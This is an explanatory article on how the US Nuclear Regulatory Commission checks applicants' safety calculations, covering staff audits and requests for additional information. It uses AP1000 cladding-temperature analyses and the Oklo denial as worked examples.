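# How safety regulators review an applicant's calculations before approval: staff audits and requests for additional information

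## What does a nuclear regulator check before it approves an application?

A nuclear regulator is a government body that decides whether a company may build, run or change a nuclear plant. In the United States, this is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Much of a company's application rests on calculations, such as how hot the fuel would get if a pipe broke, how much pressure the containment building would have to hold, and how much radiation people nearby would receive. NRC staff check whether those calculations support what the company wants to do. They have two main ways to get information beyond what is in the application. In a regulatory audit, they examine supporting files that the company keeps. In a request for additional information (RAI), they send the company a formal written question, and the answer becomes part of the application.

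### Who applies, and who has to prove what

An applicant is anyone who asks the regulator for an approval, including a company that wants to change a licence it already holds. The oldest US route has two steps, a construction permit and later an operating licence. A second route merges these into a combined licence, and lets a reactor vendor get a standard design certified once so that later plants can refer to it. POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* describes both routes, a newer third framework, and a July 2026 proposal to rewrite large parts of all three. The owner of a running plant applies for a licence amendment when it wants to make a change that the rules don't allow without approval.

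The NRC's recent approvals cover several kinds of application. In the year to May 2026, it gave TerraPower a permit to build a reactor in Wyoming, let the closed Palisades plant restart and renewed 18 operating licences, according to POWER's *How Trump’s EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026).

In all these cases the applicant has to show that the plant is safe, and the staff judge whether it has done so. The applicant makes the case because it has the drawings, the test data and the engineers, and it will be responsible for the plant afterwards. If the regulator built the safety argument itself, it would also be reviewing its own work. The NRC restated both duties in October 2026, when it began to let applicants reuse data from military and Energy Department reactor projects. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse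 DOE, DOD* reports that the agency said applicants must still meet every requirement and that it may not skip its own independent review.

### A worked example: how hot does the cladding get?

A safety calculation is an analysis showing that a plant stays within a safety limit under stated conditions. One of the best-known examples is the calculation of peak cladding temperature. Cladding is the thin metal tubing that holds a reactor's uranium pellets, and water flowing past it carries away their heat. If a large pipe breaks, the water escapes. The chain reaction stops, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel, so the emergency cooling system has to get water back into the core before the cladding overheats. The applicant calculates the highest temperature that any part of the cladding reaches in the meantime.

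In the US, the cladding temperature may not exceed 2,200 °F (about 1,200 °C). The full rule, *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*, is in the eCFR, the government's online text, and has four more criteria. Oxidation may not consume more than 17% of the cladding's thickness at any point. The hot metal may not give off more than 1% of the hydrogen that would form if all the cladding around the fuel reacted. The core must keep a shape that water can still cool, and the cooling must last as long as the decay heat requires. According to *Review of ECCS acceptance criteria and experimental basis evolution* (2026), a history of the rule, regulators chose the temperature and oxidation limits as measurable stand-ins for the requirement about the core's shape.

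The applicant has to consider pipe breaks of many sizes and in many locations, up to a complete break of the largest pipe, with water escaping from both ends. The NRC's *Transient and Accident Analyses*, a chapter of the staff's findings on a revised version of Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor, shows how one company did this for large breaks.

The calculation starts from the heat the core was producing when the pipe broke. The AP1000 has a rated power of 3,400 megawatts of heat. Plant instruments do not measure power perfectly, so Westinghouse had earlier assumed 3,468 megawatts, which is 2% more. In the revision it assumed 3,434 megawatts, only 1% more. The application neither described the instruments nor justified the smaller allowance, so the staff asked Westinghouse for a justification rather than calculating the uncertainty themselves. Westinghouse replied that AP1000 plants would use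 high-accuracy ultrasonic flow meters, and it added a condition that each plant's owner confirm the 1% before loading fuel. The NRC had approved such meters at other plants, and the staff accepted the answer.

A computer program called WCOBRA/TRAC then computes how water and steam move through the reactor. Westinghouse's model divides the pipes, steam generators and safety systems into 75 components with 87 junctions. It sorts the core's 41,448 fuel rods into five groups. The first is the hottest rod alone, the second is the 263 other rods in the same fuel assembly, and the other three each represent thousands of rods. A second program, HOTSPOT, models the hottest stretch of a rod in more detail, including the chance that the tube bursts and bits of pellet from higher up settle into the burst section.

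Many of the inputs are uncertain, such as how fast heat passes from metal to steam. Westinghouse drew values for them at random, ran the programs, repeated the process, and took its result from the spread of answers. The NRC had already approved this statistical method in a topical report, a document that sets out a method once so that many applications can cite it. In the simplest version, the analyst does 59 independent runs and compares the hottest with the limit. Each run has a 95% chance of staying below the temperature that 95% of all possible runs would stay below, so the chance that all 59 do is 0.95 to the power 59, or just under 5%. The analyst can therefore be 95% confident that the hottest run is at or above that temperature. Westinghouse needed more runs because it had to cover oxidation as well as temperature.

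The statistics are only useful if the programs model the physics correctly, so the applicant also has to compare the programs' results with experiments. Unlike most operating plants, the AP1000 sends its emergency water straight into the reactor vessel, so Westinghouse checked WCOBRA/TRAC against tests of that arrangement at two large facilities. At one of them, the computed cladding temperatures were about right at most heights and tended to be too high for the more powerful rods, an error a regulator can accept because it overstates the danger.

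The regulator also checks for plain mistakes. Westinghouse listed 35 changes and corrections it had made to its programs since 1998. In one case, HOTSPOT correctly computed the extra heat from the fallen pellet fragments but cancelled it out later in the code. Westinghouse estimated the effect at 70 °F during the phase when water refills the core.

Whether 70 °F matters depends on the margin, the distance between the calculated temperature and the limit. A letter from a two-reactor plant in Pennsylvania, Beaver Valley Power Station's *10 CFR 50.46 Report of Changes or Errors in ECCS Evaluation Models* (2004), gives four results, from which the margins follow:

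| Reactor and size of break | Calculated peak (°F) | Margin to 2,200 °F |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1, large | 1,996 | 204 |
| Unit 1, small | 1,849 | 351 |
| Unit 2, large | 2,044 | 156 |
| Unit 2, small | 2,105 | 95 |

An error as large as the HOTSPOT error would have used up nearly half of Unit 2's large-break margin. Partly for this reason, owners must keep reporting to the NRC after approval. At least once a year, they report every change or error that affects the temperature, and they must report within 30 days if the effects add up to more than 50 °F. Increases and decreases both count, so a 30-degree increase and a 30-degree decrease add up to 60. The total for Unit 1's large-break analysis had just passed 50 °F when the plant wrote its letter.

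Staff do not reconsider the 2,200 °F limit when they review an application. Anyone who thinks the limit is wrong has to petition for a new rule. Two petitions challenged it, and the NRC (2021) denied both.

### What the staff measure the proof against

Reviewers work from the Standard Review Plan, an NRC manual that sets out what to check and what to accept for each subject in an application. Its section numbers correspond to those in the application. For example, section 15.6 of Westinghouse's *AP1000 Design Control Document* covers pipe breaks and other ways of losing coolant, and the staff judged its large-break analysis against section 15.6.5 of the plan and a separate guide to realistic cooling calculations.

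The plan is guidance, and an applicant may meet the underlying rule in some other way. An applicant for a new design has to compare the design with the edition of the plan in force six months before the NRC formally accepts the application. In March 2007 the NRC changed its criteria for accidents in which a control rod shoots out of the core. For the AP1000, which the NRC had already certified, the staff kept judging that accident by the 1981 text.

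The legal standard for approval is reasonable assurance of adequate protection. For an operating licence, the NRC must find reasonable assurance that the plant can run without endangering public health and safety. For a construction permit, some design questions may still be open, but the NRC must find reasonable assurance that the applicant will settle them before the plant is finished. Neither finding means that the risk is zero. The cooling rule similarly requires "a high level of probability" that the plant stays within the limits. The regulations attach no percentage to either phrase, so two competent reviewers could disagree about whether the same margin is enough.

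### The order of a review

A review often starts before there is an application. The NRC encourages early talks, most recently in *Regulatory Pathways and Licensing Readiness for Near Term Large Light-Water Reactor Deployment* (2026), its slides for companies planning large reactors. Such talks can expose a weak calculation while it is still easy to fix. In its pre-application review of the AP1000, the NRC found that Westinghouse had not justified its method for calculating the peak cladding temperature in a small break that uncovers the core. Talks can also take place years before a planned change. Southern Nuclear, which operates the Vogtle plant in Georgia, told the NRC that it would apply in the third quarter of 2027 to use a new type of fuel assembly, hoped for approval a year later, and planned to start using it in spring 2029.

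The staff first carry out an acceptance review to check whether the application is complete enough to examine, before they assess its safety. Nuclear Engineering International reported that Westinghouse's 2026 request to renew the AP1000's certification had to pass this check before the staff would docket it and begin the detailed work. For licence amendments, the NRC's *License Amendment Review Procedures* (2020) assign a project manager to coordinate the check, agree a schedule and an estimate of hours with the technical branches, and issue a public notice of the proposed change.

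The NRC dockets an application by entering it in the official record, called the docket. Everything the applicant formally submits afterwards goes there too, with trade secrets blacked out in the public copy. *Regulatory Audits* (2019), an NRC instruction for staff, requires any information they rely on for a finding to be on the docket. A reviewer who has seen a convincing spreadsheet at the applicant's office cannot base an approval on it until the applicant submits it or the relevant part. This restriction is inconvenient for both sides, but an opponent in a hearing, a judge or an NRC engineer twenty years later can test a decision only if its grounds are on record.

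During the detailed review, specialists in each field review their parts of the application. They send requests for additional information, hold audits, and sometimes run their own calculations. They then record their findings on whether the application meets the rules in a safety evaluation. The AP1000 chapter follows the usual pattern: for each change, the staff describe what Westinghouse proposed, discuss its reasons, and say whether they accept the change and under which rule. The NRC expects the staff to state the legal and technical basis for every conclusion.

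Some applications then go to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts that Congress set up in 1957. According to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026), the NRC published a rule in November that limits the committee to reviews required by statute and to "novel or noteworthy" safety issues. The committee would no longer have to review licence renewals. The rule takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections by 17 December.

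The NRC holds two kinds of hearing. Federal law requires the first, called a mandatory hearing, before the NRC permits construction of a power reactor, even if nobody objects. The NRC has loosened the format of these hearings, and its *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026) removed two provisions that specified which environmental findings the presiding officer had to make. A contested hearing, the second kind, takes place when someone with a stake in the outcome raises a specific objection that the NRC agrees to hear. According to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), new rules sort contested cases into three tracks by complexity. The rules apply to proceedings that the NRC announces on or after 3 December 2026. A contested hearing can run alongside the technical review, so it does not always follow the safety evaluation.

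The regulator may approve the application, deny it, or approve it with conditions, such as the one about flow meters. The applicant can also withdraw it. An executive order of May 2025 directed the NRC to decide within 18 months on applications for new reactors and within 12 months on applications to continue operating existing ones.

### Why the staff read selectively

NRC staff do not read everything, however long the review lasts. An application describes the methods, main inputs and results. The detailed calculations usually stay in the applicant's files, where the NRC can ask to see them.

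The NRC's workload makes it unlikely that staff retrace every accident analysis line by line. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2017) that the NRC reviewed more than 2,500 applications a year, or about ten every working day. That total covers everything from reactor construction to waste disposal, and most of the applications were surely much smaller than a reactor design, so it is a poor guide to how many accident analyses the NRC receives.

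NRC reviewers choose which material to check, so their findings depend a good deal on that choice. They may request particular documents or sample the analyses, and they can examine procedures and computer codes as well as finished calculations.

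## How does a staff audit of supporting calculations work?

When NRC staff audit an applicant's supporting files, they also talk to the engineers who produced them. They follow an office instruction called LIC-111, which the NRC first issued in 2008 and replaced with Revision 1 in October 2019. By September 2025 staff were working under Revision 2, which they cite in the NRC's *September 17-18, 2025, Regulatory Audit Plan for Topical Report ANP-10300* (2025). Recent audit plans and reports still show the main steps of Revision 1.

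Staff audit an application to understand it, to verify what it says, or to identify information that the applicant must put on the docket. They did all three in February 2026, when they audited a Westinghouse method for calculating loss-of-coolant accidents in plants with two cooling loops, where some of the emergency water enters above the core and has to drain down through rising steam. According to the NRC's *Regulatory Audit Report for Topical Report WCAP-16996-P/NP-A, Revision 1, Supplement 1*, the staff asked what Westinghouse meant by "initial PCT" (peak cladding temperature) in one table, and a short explanation settled the question. They asked where the analysis supported a particular claim, and Westinghouse showed them the figures. They also asked for which break sizes the water entering above the core would matter, and after Westinghouse explained, they decided that they needed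 this answer on the docket.

### Choosing the team and writing the plan

A supervisor chooses the audit team's leader and other members. They can be technical reviewers, project managers, contractors or staff from other agencies, and the NRC expects at least one member to have completed a formal qualification programme. Teams can be small. The NRC assigned three reviewers and a project manager to the September 2025 audit of a calculation method from the fuel supplier Framatome. In March 2026, staff from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a government research centre, joined the NRC for an audit at Framatome's site in Richland, Washington.

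The team then draws up an audit plan, and the leader's supervisor approves it. The plan gives the background, the rules and guidance that apply, the scope, the files and topics the staff want to cover, each member's area, the dates and places, and the date when the report is due. A simple plan takes one or two pages, and a complex one takes eight to ten or more. Staff should issue the plan at least 14 days before the audit, or as early as practicable, so that the applicant can collect the files and make the right engineers available.

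The NRC also puts the plan in its public online library, with trade secrets removed, but the public may see it later than the applicant does. In April 2026, staff audited two programs that Westinghouse uses to design reactor cores. They had issued the plan 14 days earlier, according to the NRC's *Regulatory Audit Report for Westinghouse Electric Company Topical Report WCAP-18965-P/NP*. The NRC (2026) released it to the public six days before the audit began. Outsiders could not have attended the discussions even with earlier notice, because the NRC treated them as proprietary.

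### What the staff asked for in one 2026 audit

The NRC's *Audit Plan for the Regulatory Audit of the Topical Report WCAP-19042-P/NP* shows how specific the questions can be. The plan concerns proTK, an electronic system made by Mirion that measures the neutrons in a reactor to track its power. Westinghouse asked the NRC to approve the system in October 2025. The NRC accepted the request for detailed review in April 2026, after Westinghouse had sent more information.

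The plan has 11 questions. Most of them start from a passage in Westinghouse's report that the staff found too thin. Four examples:

| What Westinghouse's report contained | What the staff asked for | Files they wanted to read |
|---|---|---|
| Three commercial microprocessors, with little on their qualification | Evidence that the chips are fit for nuclear safety use | Quality and accreditation records of the test facilities |
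| A statement that other reports had found the system to comply with a software standard | A summary of the analysis behind that statement | The reports by the outside checking team |
| Too little on watchdog timers, which detect when a program has stalled | How the timers keep the system's behaviour predictable | Documents on the timers and on how the software handles errors |
| A claim of "strict segregation" between communications and safety functions | How the design achieves this | An assessment of whether the operating system suits safety uses |

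The staff also asked what Westinghouse meant by "Qualified in project" in one table, whether anyone had tested how the equipment ages under radiation, and which of the tests listed as future work had since taken place.

The staff asked for 27 documents by title, along with broader categories such as test procedures. Most were software plans and technical descriptions, but the list included two analyses of how components could fail and two of reliability. The staff also wanted the records of any failed tests, proof that the companies had corrected the faults, and Westinghouse's own audit of Mirion's quality assurance. An applicant has little reason to put such material in a summary of its results, so an audit seems most useful for obtaining it.

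The staff would read the files through an online portal until the end of September. During that period, they would also meet engineers from both companies in person, from 13 to 17 July. The staff could add files to their list every week.

Staff can ask about a single graph in a calculation. The NRC's *July 27-30, 2026, Regulatory Audit Plan for Framatome Topical Report ANP-10359P* (2026) covers Framatome's methods for fuel rods with chromium-coated cladding. Staff requested the data and analysis behind one graph of the hydrogen in the cladding and another of how much the rods grow. They also asked how Framatome had worked out its model of creep, the slow deformation of metal under load, how it had estimated the uncertainty, and whether there were any tests on rods with deliberately cracked cladding.

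### Reading the files

The audit normally opens with an entrance briefing, in which the audit leader goes through the plan with the applicant. In longer audits, the staff and the applicant may also meet at the end of each day to discuss progress and possible problems. The NRC generally does not announce the entrance and exit briefings or hold them in public.

Staff may read the applicant's controlled records at any time during the audit. If the applicant uses a form to retrieve stored documents, the staff can use it too. The NRC wants the staff to focus on detailed reports, design files and procedures that the applicant does not have to submit, and to ask the engineers how they used the information. If the staff find a possible immediate safety concern, they must tell NRC management at once, and the regional office may follow up with an inspection.

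The files normally stay where they are, but the audit leader may take a document away for a good reason, such as settling an important safety issue faster. The applicant has to agree first and gets a chance to mark trade secrets. The audit report should record what the staff took.

Staff may not informally borrow anything, including data files, computer codes and procedures, even for a short time. A reviewer who wants to run the applicant's code with different inputs must do so at the audit site or ask the applicant to put the code on the docket. Audits are therefore poorly suited to long independent calculations.

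Many recent audits have taken place partly or wholly online. The applicant sets up a portal, often called an electronic reading room, and gives reviewers passwords. For the 2025 Framatome audit, the NRC required the reading room to block printing, saving and downloading. The proTK portal also had to display its conditions of use at login, and each reviewer had to accept them.

The NRC explains in Revision 1 that downloads are blocked because a file that staff receive or collect can become an official agency record, which the NRC then has to keep. When it receives a Freedom of Information Act request, the NRC must also consider every relevant document in its employees' possession, whether or not it is on the docket. If a reviewer only reads a file on the applicant's portal, the NRC does not take possession of it.

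The applicant can have some say in what goes into the reading room. For the 2025 audit, the room was to hold only supporting and reference material cited in Framatome's report, unless Framatome and NRC management agreed otherwise. The staff asked for calculations and other documents relevant to three conditions on the use of the method, and offered to discuss what was relevant if Framatome was unsure. Under such terms, a reviewer would have trouble finding a calculation that the report did not mention.

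### Why a good answer still has to go on the docket

Because the staff must base their findings only on docketed information, the applicant has to submit whatever the staff rely on from an audit. The staff usually ask for it with a request for additional information (RAI). If they only need the applicant to confirm a fact they have already seen, they can send a shorter request for confirmation of information (RCI). The applicant can also submit the information without being asked.

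The rule applies to trivial matters too. In the core-design audit, the NRC staff noticed that two tables in Westinghouse's report had no headings. Westinghouse supplied the headings during the audit, but the staff still concluded that a request for additional information (RAI) was necessary.

In the loss-of-coolant audit, the NRC staff and Westinghouse discussed 38 topics. The staff decided that 13 needed a request for additional information (RAI), four might need one, and 21 did not. For five of the 13, the RAI was meant only to document what Westinghouse had already explained. One of these five topics was about experiments on how water drains down against rising steam. The staff wanted to know whether the test equipment was enough like the top of a real core, and Westinghouse showed them cross-sections of both.

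The staff also wanted Westinghouse to justify its modelling on six other topics. For instance, they asked whether it had checked one of its claims against its many earlier calculations. Westinghouse said it had reviewed simulations and tests, but acknowledged that a rigorous answer might take more work.

Sometimes the engineers cannot resolve the staff's question by explaining. In the core-design audit, the staff pointed out that Westinghouse's validation studies covered a different range of burnup, a measure of how much energy the fuel has produced, from the limit Westinghouse wanted approved. Westinghouse replied that there was little experimental data at high burnup. The staff decided to send a request for additional information (RAI), and said under a related topic that they might need to restrict the burnup at which plants could use the programs.

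When a file satisfies the reviewer, it is harder to tell whether the reviewer has relied on it. In the same audit, the staff asked about some sensitivity studies, which show how much a result changes when an input changes. Westinghouse gave them the supporting documents, and after reading these the staff asked for nothing more. Formally, any finding will rest on the description in Westinghouse's report. But the reviewers presumably trust that description more after reading the supporting documents, which someone who has only the docket can't do. Reviewers must judge for themselves whether they relied on a file or only understood the application better because of it.

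### The exit briefing and the audit report

The audit ends with an exit briefing, where the leader presents preliminary results that NRC managers can still change. The team then writes an audit report, also called an audit summary. Under Revision 1, it gives the dates, places and participants, lists the files the staff examined, describes the discussions, and identifies any RAIs to come. If a question is still open, the staff have to say how they expect to close it.

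The audit report is due within 90 days of the end of the audit or before the decision that the audit supports, whichever is sooner. The NRC does not always meet this deadline. The core-design audit ended on 16 April 2026, and the NRC (2026) released its report 84 days later. The loss-of-coolant audit ended on 13 February, but the NRC (2026) dated its report 7 July, 144 days later. The staff had planned a follow-on audit for a related Westinghouse report, so they may not yet have considered the work complete.

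Staff may not state licensing conclusions in the audit report, because the NRC cannot base a decision on an audit alone. The 2008 version of LIC-111 allowed "audit conclusions", but in 2019 the NRC dropped that phrase and told staff to record facts and observations. In the two Westinghouse reports, when an answer satisfied the staff, they usually wrote that they saw no need for an RAI, rather than that the model was acceptable. Licensing conclusions belong in the safety evaluation, where staff can discuss the audit again.

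The NRC may show the applicant a draft of the audit report so the applicant can correct factual errors and point out trade secrets. For another Westinghouse fuel report, the NRC used the company's markup of proprietary information to prepare the public version of its audit report.

Reviewers can destroy most of their notes and drafts once they have used them in a final document. But they must keep notes that they circulated to colleagues for official purposes and that contain unique information needed to understand the decision. Staff must also keep all their communications with the applicant if someone has requested a hearing or might request one.

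### What the NRC gains and what outsiders lose

In Revision 1, the NRC encourages staff to use audits "as frequently as is appropriate" because it expects audits to make reviews more efficient. The two Westinghouse audits fit that expectation. They covered 67 topics in total, and the staff settled 42 of them without an RAI or a proposed condition. If the staff had worked only in writing, many of those 42 might have required formal questions and answers.

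It is hard to tell how much time the audits saved. Revision 1 sets no performance measures for audits. Both reports end with nearly identical sentences saying the audit helped the staff work more efficiently, without giving a number.

Talking probably also makes applicants more candid. An engineer can admit a doubt in a meeting without first writing a formal letter and getting it approved. Westinghouse's admission that a rigorous answer might take more work may be an example, although the NRC then included the admission in a public report.

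An audit also lets applicants protect their trade secrets. They keep the files, and the NRC removes proprietary details from what it publishes. The loss-of-coolant audit was closed to the public for the same reason.

The disadvantages fall mostly on outsiders. The audit report is supposed to list each file in enough detail for someone to find it again in the applicant's system. In the public versions of both Westinghouse reports, that list is blank, and the core-design report has only ten empty numbered lines. Parts of the discussion are also missing. In the loss-of-coolant report, the NRC staff asked for "comprehensive evidence" for one of Westinghouse's assertions, heard its explanation and decided that they needed an RAI, but the public cannot see the assertion. Not every audit is this secretive. The public plan for the proTK audit includes the titles of all 27 documents.

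Outsiders can read and challenge the public part of the docket, but they have little chance of checking whether the staff picked the right files or read them correctly. A later NRC engineer can check this more easily, because the unredacted report shows which files to ask for. The NRC requires licensees to keep records connected with their licensed activities, but the engineer still depends on the company having kept the right version.

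## How does a request for additional information work, and what if it goes unanswered?

The staff uses some requests for additional information (RAIs) to have the applicant docket information that the staff saw in an audit. It uses others to ask about gaps it noticed while reading the application.

Section 182 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 lets the NRC demand further written statements under oath or affirmation. Section 2.102 of the NRC's regulations, in Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR), applies this power to reviews by letting staff require more information from an applicant. Under section 2.108, the NRC may deny the application if the applicant fails to respond within 30 days or another period the NRC has specified.

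NRC staff handle requests for additional information (RAIs) under office instruction LIC-115, *Processing Requests for Additional Information* (2021), which was due for recertification on 9 August 2026. RAIs remain in use, and in June 2026 the NRC released one about a control rod design, *RAI-11212-R1 Requests for Additional Information* (2026). The rules behind them may still change. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gives late February 2027 as the expected date for the NRC's final rule on reactor licensing.

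### The rule, the issue and the question

A request for additional information (RAI) starts with the rule the applicant has to meet and any relevant guidance. It then explains which passage of the application falls short, why, and what harm could follow. It ends with a question, which should ask for everything the staff need to resolve the issue.

LIC-115 includes a model RAI about a licensee that wants to change its plant's licence. The licensee has calculated how much of each radioactive substance would be in the air where workers handle fuel. Those amounts affect the workers' estimated radiation dose.

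The model cites three regulations for the rule. One requires the plant's safety report to describe the kinds and quantities of radioactive material the plant will produce. The other two require the licensee to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable and to use engineering controls, where practical, to limit radioactive material in the air. The model also cites the Standard Review Plan, which calls for a table of the airborne concentration of each substance, with the models and parameters used to calculate them.

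The licensee has left out 11 radionuclides (radioactive forms of elements) because it does not expect them to be present, although the plant's current safety report lists them in very low quantities. The staff do not see why some of them would be absent, given what the spent fuel pool should contain and which related radionuclides the licensee did include. They add that high airborne concentrations could expose workers to more radiation or complicate refuelling. The staff then ask the licensee to explain its assumptions and how it decided that the 11 radionuclides would not be present.

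The NRC does not explain the physics, but it has good reason to ask. Some of the 11 substances do not disappear soon after the reactor shuts down, even though all have half-lives of less than three hours, because longer-lived substances keep producing them. Barium-137m, for example, has a half-life of under three minutes, but it comes from caesium-137, which has a half-life of about 30 years and is plentiful in spent fuel. Most of the gamma radiation that people attribute to caesium-137 comes from barium-137m. Leaving out barium-137m could therefore understate the dose, unless the licensee had already counted its radiation under caesium.

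The NRC wants reviewers to request the relevant information from a calculation or report rather than the full document. Reviewers also should not ask for anything already on the docket or reopen a method that the NRC has approved in a topical report. They may ask for more information even when nothing is missing, for instance to get inputs for their own calculations.

### A draft evaluation with holes

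Reviewers should start drafting the safety evaluation before they write their RAIs. They write the findings they can already support and leave gaps, which the NRC calls "holes", where they lack information. Each RAI should fill a hole. In the radionuclide example, the reviewer presumably could not yet write that the licensee had properly described the airborne material.

Drafting first makes it harder to ask questions out of curiosity, because the reviewer has to know which finding depends on the answer. A branch chief, who manages a group of reviewers, should read the draft before approving the requests for additional information. Branch chiefs can agree to skip the draft, mainly in emergencies or when writing it would cause too much delay, but the NRC wants this to be rare.

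With this method, a reviewer who has already written most of a favourable evaluation may focus on finishing it and be less inclined to question the parts that look complete.

It also does little to help outsiders. The draft is a working document that the NRC does not have to put in its document library, and the final safety evaluation does not have to mention the RAIs or the answers. Members of the public can usually read the RAIs and answers, but may have to guess which finding depended on them.

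### When a yes is enough

A request for confirmation of information (RCI) is formally a type of RAI and begins with the same two parts, the rule and the issue. The staff then state a fact they have already seen and ask the applicant to confirm it, rather than asking an open question.

The NRC added RCIs to LIC-115 in 2021. In an RCI, reviewers deliberately ask a question that the applicant can answer with yes or no, and they supply the answer themselves. The NRC's *Request for Additional Information Job Aid* (2018) had told reviewers of new reactors to avoid both practices.

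In one of the NRC's examples, an applicant seeks to renew a plant's licence but gives too little detail about inspections of the spray piping in its containment. During an audit, the staff read in a plant manual that inspectors will examine six patches, each nine inches square. In the RCI, the staff repeat this and other details from the manual and ask the applicant whether they are accurate.

An RCI is quick, but an applicant may agree with whatever the staff have written. The NRC therefore limits RCIs to simple facts in which the staff have high confidence. Another of its examples seems to stretch that limit. An applicant says it analysed metal fatigue for a certain number of loading cycles, enough to cover 80 years of operation, but the calculation it cites used a different number. The staff ask the applicant to confirm the number in the calculation. Confirmation would correct the record,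 but it would not establish whether that number of cycles still covers 80 years.

The applicant can answer an RCI with more than a confirmation. If it confirms which edition of an engineering code the plant follows but adds that one system now follows another edition, the staff have new information to review, and the RCI has in effect become an ordinary RAI.

### How long the applicant has to answer

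After the branch chief approves a request for additional information (RAI), the project manager sends the applicant a draft. The project manager asks whether the applicant can answer within 30 days, whether it wants a call to clarify the questions, and whether the draft contains trade secrets.

The clarification call may be private, so the NRC restricts what the parties can discuss. Staff can explain what they mean and suggest clearer wording, but the applicant may not try out answers to see whether the staff would accept them. Any discussion of the technical substance should take place in a public meeting or call.

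The project manager should issue the final RAI within five business days of the call, or within three for a design certification. The time to answer depends on the type of facility:

| | Power reactors | Non-power facilities, such as research reactors |
|---|---|---|
| Normal time | 30 days | 60 days |
| With the branch chiefs' agreement | Up to 60 days | Up to 120 days |
| With division management's approval | More than 60 days | More than 120 days |

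For topical reports, the staff and the applicant agree on a date. In reviews of new reactors, the 30 days start when the NRC sends the draft and restart if it has to send a revised one.

A long list of questions can take months to answer. The NRC's *Requests for Additional Information Regarding SHINE Medical Technologies, LLC’s Construction Permit Application* lists the exchanges about a planned medical isotope factory, which took place several years before LIC-115 existed. SHINE answered a request of 25 March 2015 in five instalments, the last on 23 July.

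### Asking again, or not asking at all

The NRC wants each technical branch to send only one round of RAIs per application. For another round from the same branch in the same technical area, the project manager needs the agreement of both technical and licensing division management. Before seeking it, the reviewer, the project manager and the branch chiefs review the draft evaluation again and discuss whether a meeting, a call or an audit would work better.

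The NRC prefers fewer rounds of requests for efficiency, since repeated rounds can make the staff miss their deadlines. It also says that this preference must not interfere with safety. It accepts that staff may need more rounds if the application is long or complex, or if the applicant did not properly answer the original questions.

Needing management's permission to ask again probably changes how reviewers write their requests, because it gives them a reason to ask for more at the start. The NRC tells them to avoid open-ended requests, but also to consider a broader question if a narrow one might lead to a follow-up. Some reviewers may also be tempted to accept an answer with too little detail rather than ask management for permission.

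The staff can also decide that a question is not worth sending. The NRC does not want them to pursue every small uncertainty, because they need reasonable assurance rather than zero risk. But if the applicant has not addressed a legal requirement at all, they should send an RAI even when the risk is low. In the NRC's example, an applicant revises its analysis of an accident that could create harsh conditions in a plant's turbine building, but does not explain how it will meet a rule about electrical equipment exposed to those conditions.

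An RAI may not be warranted if the risk is low, the applicant has addressed the requirement, and the reviewer only wants more detail. Suppose an applicant asks to test a plant's containment for leaks less often, using an approved method that carries very little risk. The applicant mentions that emergency measures introduced after the Fukushima accident reduce the risk further. The reviewer may not need to ask by how much, because the answer would not change the conclusion.

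This reasoning depends on the risk estimate being right. In the leak-test example, NRC staff had already reviewed the estimate in a topical report. If a reviewer relied on an applicant's unchecked estimate, an error in it could keep the reviewer from asking the question that would have exposed the error. Staff have also differed on how to apply the idea. In 2021, the NRC's inspector general found that staff who license spent-fuel storage and transport did not all understand it the same way.

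### What the NRC can do about a missing or poor answer

The project manager tracks late answers and reports significant delays to management. If the NRC might deny the application, staff should put the agreed response date on record, and LIC-115 provides a warning they can include in the request. For non-power facilities, which tend to have fewer resources, denial should be a last resort.

When the NRC denies an application under section 2.108, it publishes a notice. The applicant then has 30 days to demand a hearing, and other people whose interests are affected can ask to take part. If the NRC has already announced a hearing, the staff cannot deny the application on their own and must ask the official presiding over the hearing to rule on it, according to FindLaw's *Denial of application for failure to supply information*.

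Since August 2026, the NRC has also been able to penalize applicants financially. It charges them for staff time spent on a review, up to a maximum set at the start. Under the NRC's *Establishment and Management of Fixed Fee Caps* (2026), it can raise that maximum only for "applicant failure". Incomplete, poor or late answers to RAIs or audit questions can qualify. The failure must have been within the control of a diligent applicant, the NRC must not have caused it, and it must lead to substantial delay or significantly more work. Denial is a drastic response to one weak answer, so applicants may take the threat of a higher bill more seriously.

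### The Oklo case

In January 2022, the NRC used section 2.108 to deny an application from Oklo, a Californian company that wanted to build a small reactor called Aurora at Idaho National Laboratory. Aurora would generate about 1.5 megawatts of electricity and use heat pipes to carry heat out of its core, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC denies Oklo licence application*. According to Oklo's safety analysis report, *Part II* (2020), a single fuel assembly at the Diablo Canyon plant in California produces about four times as much power as the whole Aurora core.

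Oklo applied for a combined licence in March 2020. According to the NRC's *Denial of the Aurora Combined Operating License Application* (2022), the staff found too many gaps in their acceptance review to plan a full review. They would normally have told Oklo what was missing and waited to docket the application. Instead, they docketed it in June and planned to spend about five months settling four basic topics with Oklo before scheduling the detailed review.

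Two of the topics were never settled. One was the maximum credible accident, the worst accident Oklo considered possible. Oklo assumed that the reactor lost its normal means of removing heat and that one of its three shutdown rods failed to insert, and calculated that no radioactive material would escape. The other was which parts of the plant counted as safety-related and therefore had to meet strict quality rules.

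#### What the staff asked

One RAI came from a two-day audit by video conference in August 2020. Oklo told the NRC staff about the thermal bonds that join the heat pipes to the parts on either side. Heat from the fuel has to cross these bonds, so they affect how hot the fuel gets. In *Request for Additional Information Regarding the Oklo MCA Heat Transfer* (Mazza, 2020), the NRC asked Oklo to describe the bonds in its safety report and provide evidence that they would work as its model assumed.

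Another RAI, *Request for Additional Information Regarding the Oklo Step 1* (Mazza, 2020), concerned safety-related equipment, which the NRC defines as equipment that a plant relies on to shut down the reactor or to prevent or limit an accident. Oklo's own analysis relied on an automatic system that inserts the shutdown rods, so the staff thought that several parts of Aurora met the definition. They asked how Oklo would assure the quality of such parts and which engineering standards it had used. The NRC sent a draft on 15 September, discussed it with Oklo on 23 September, issued the final version that afternoon, and asked for an answer by 23 October.

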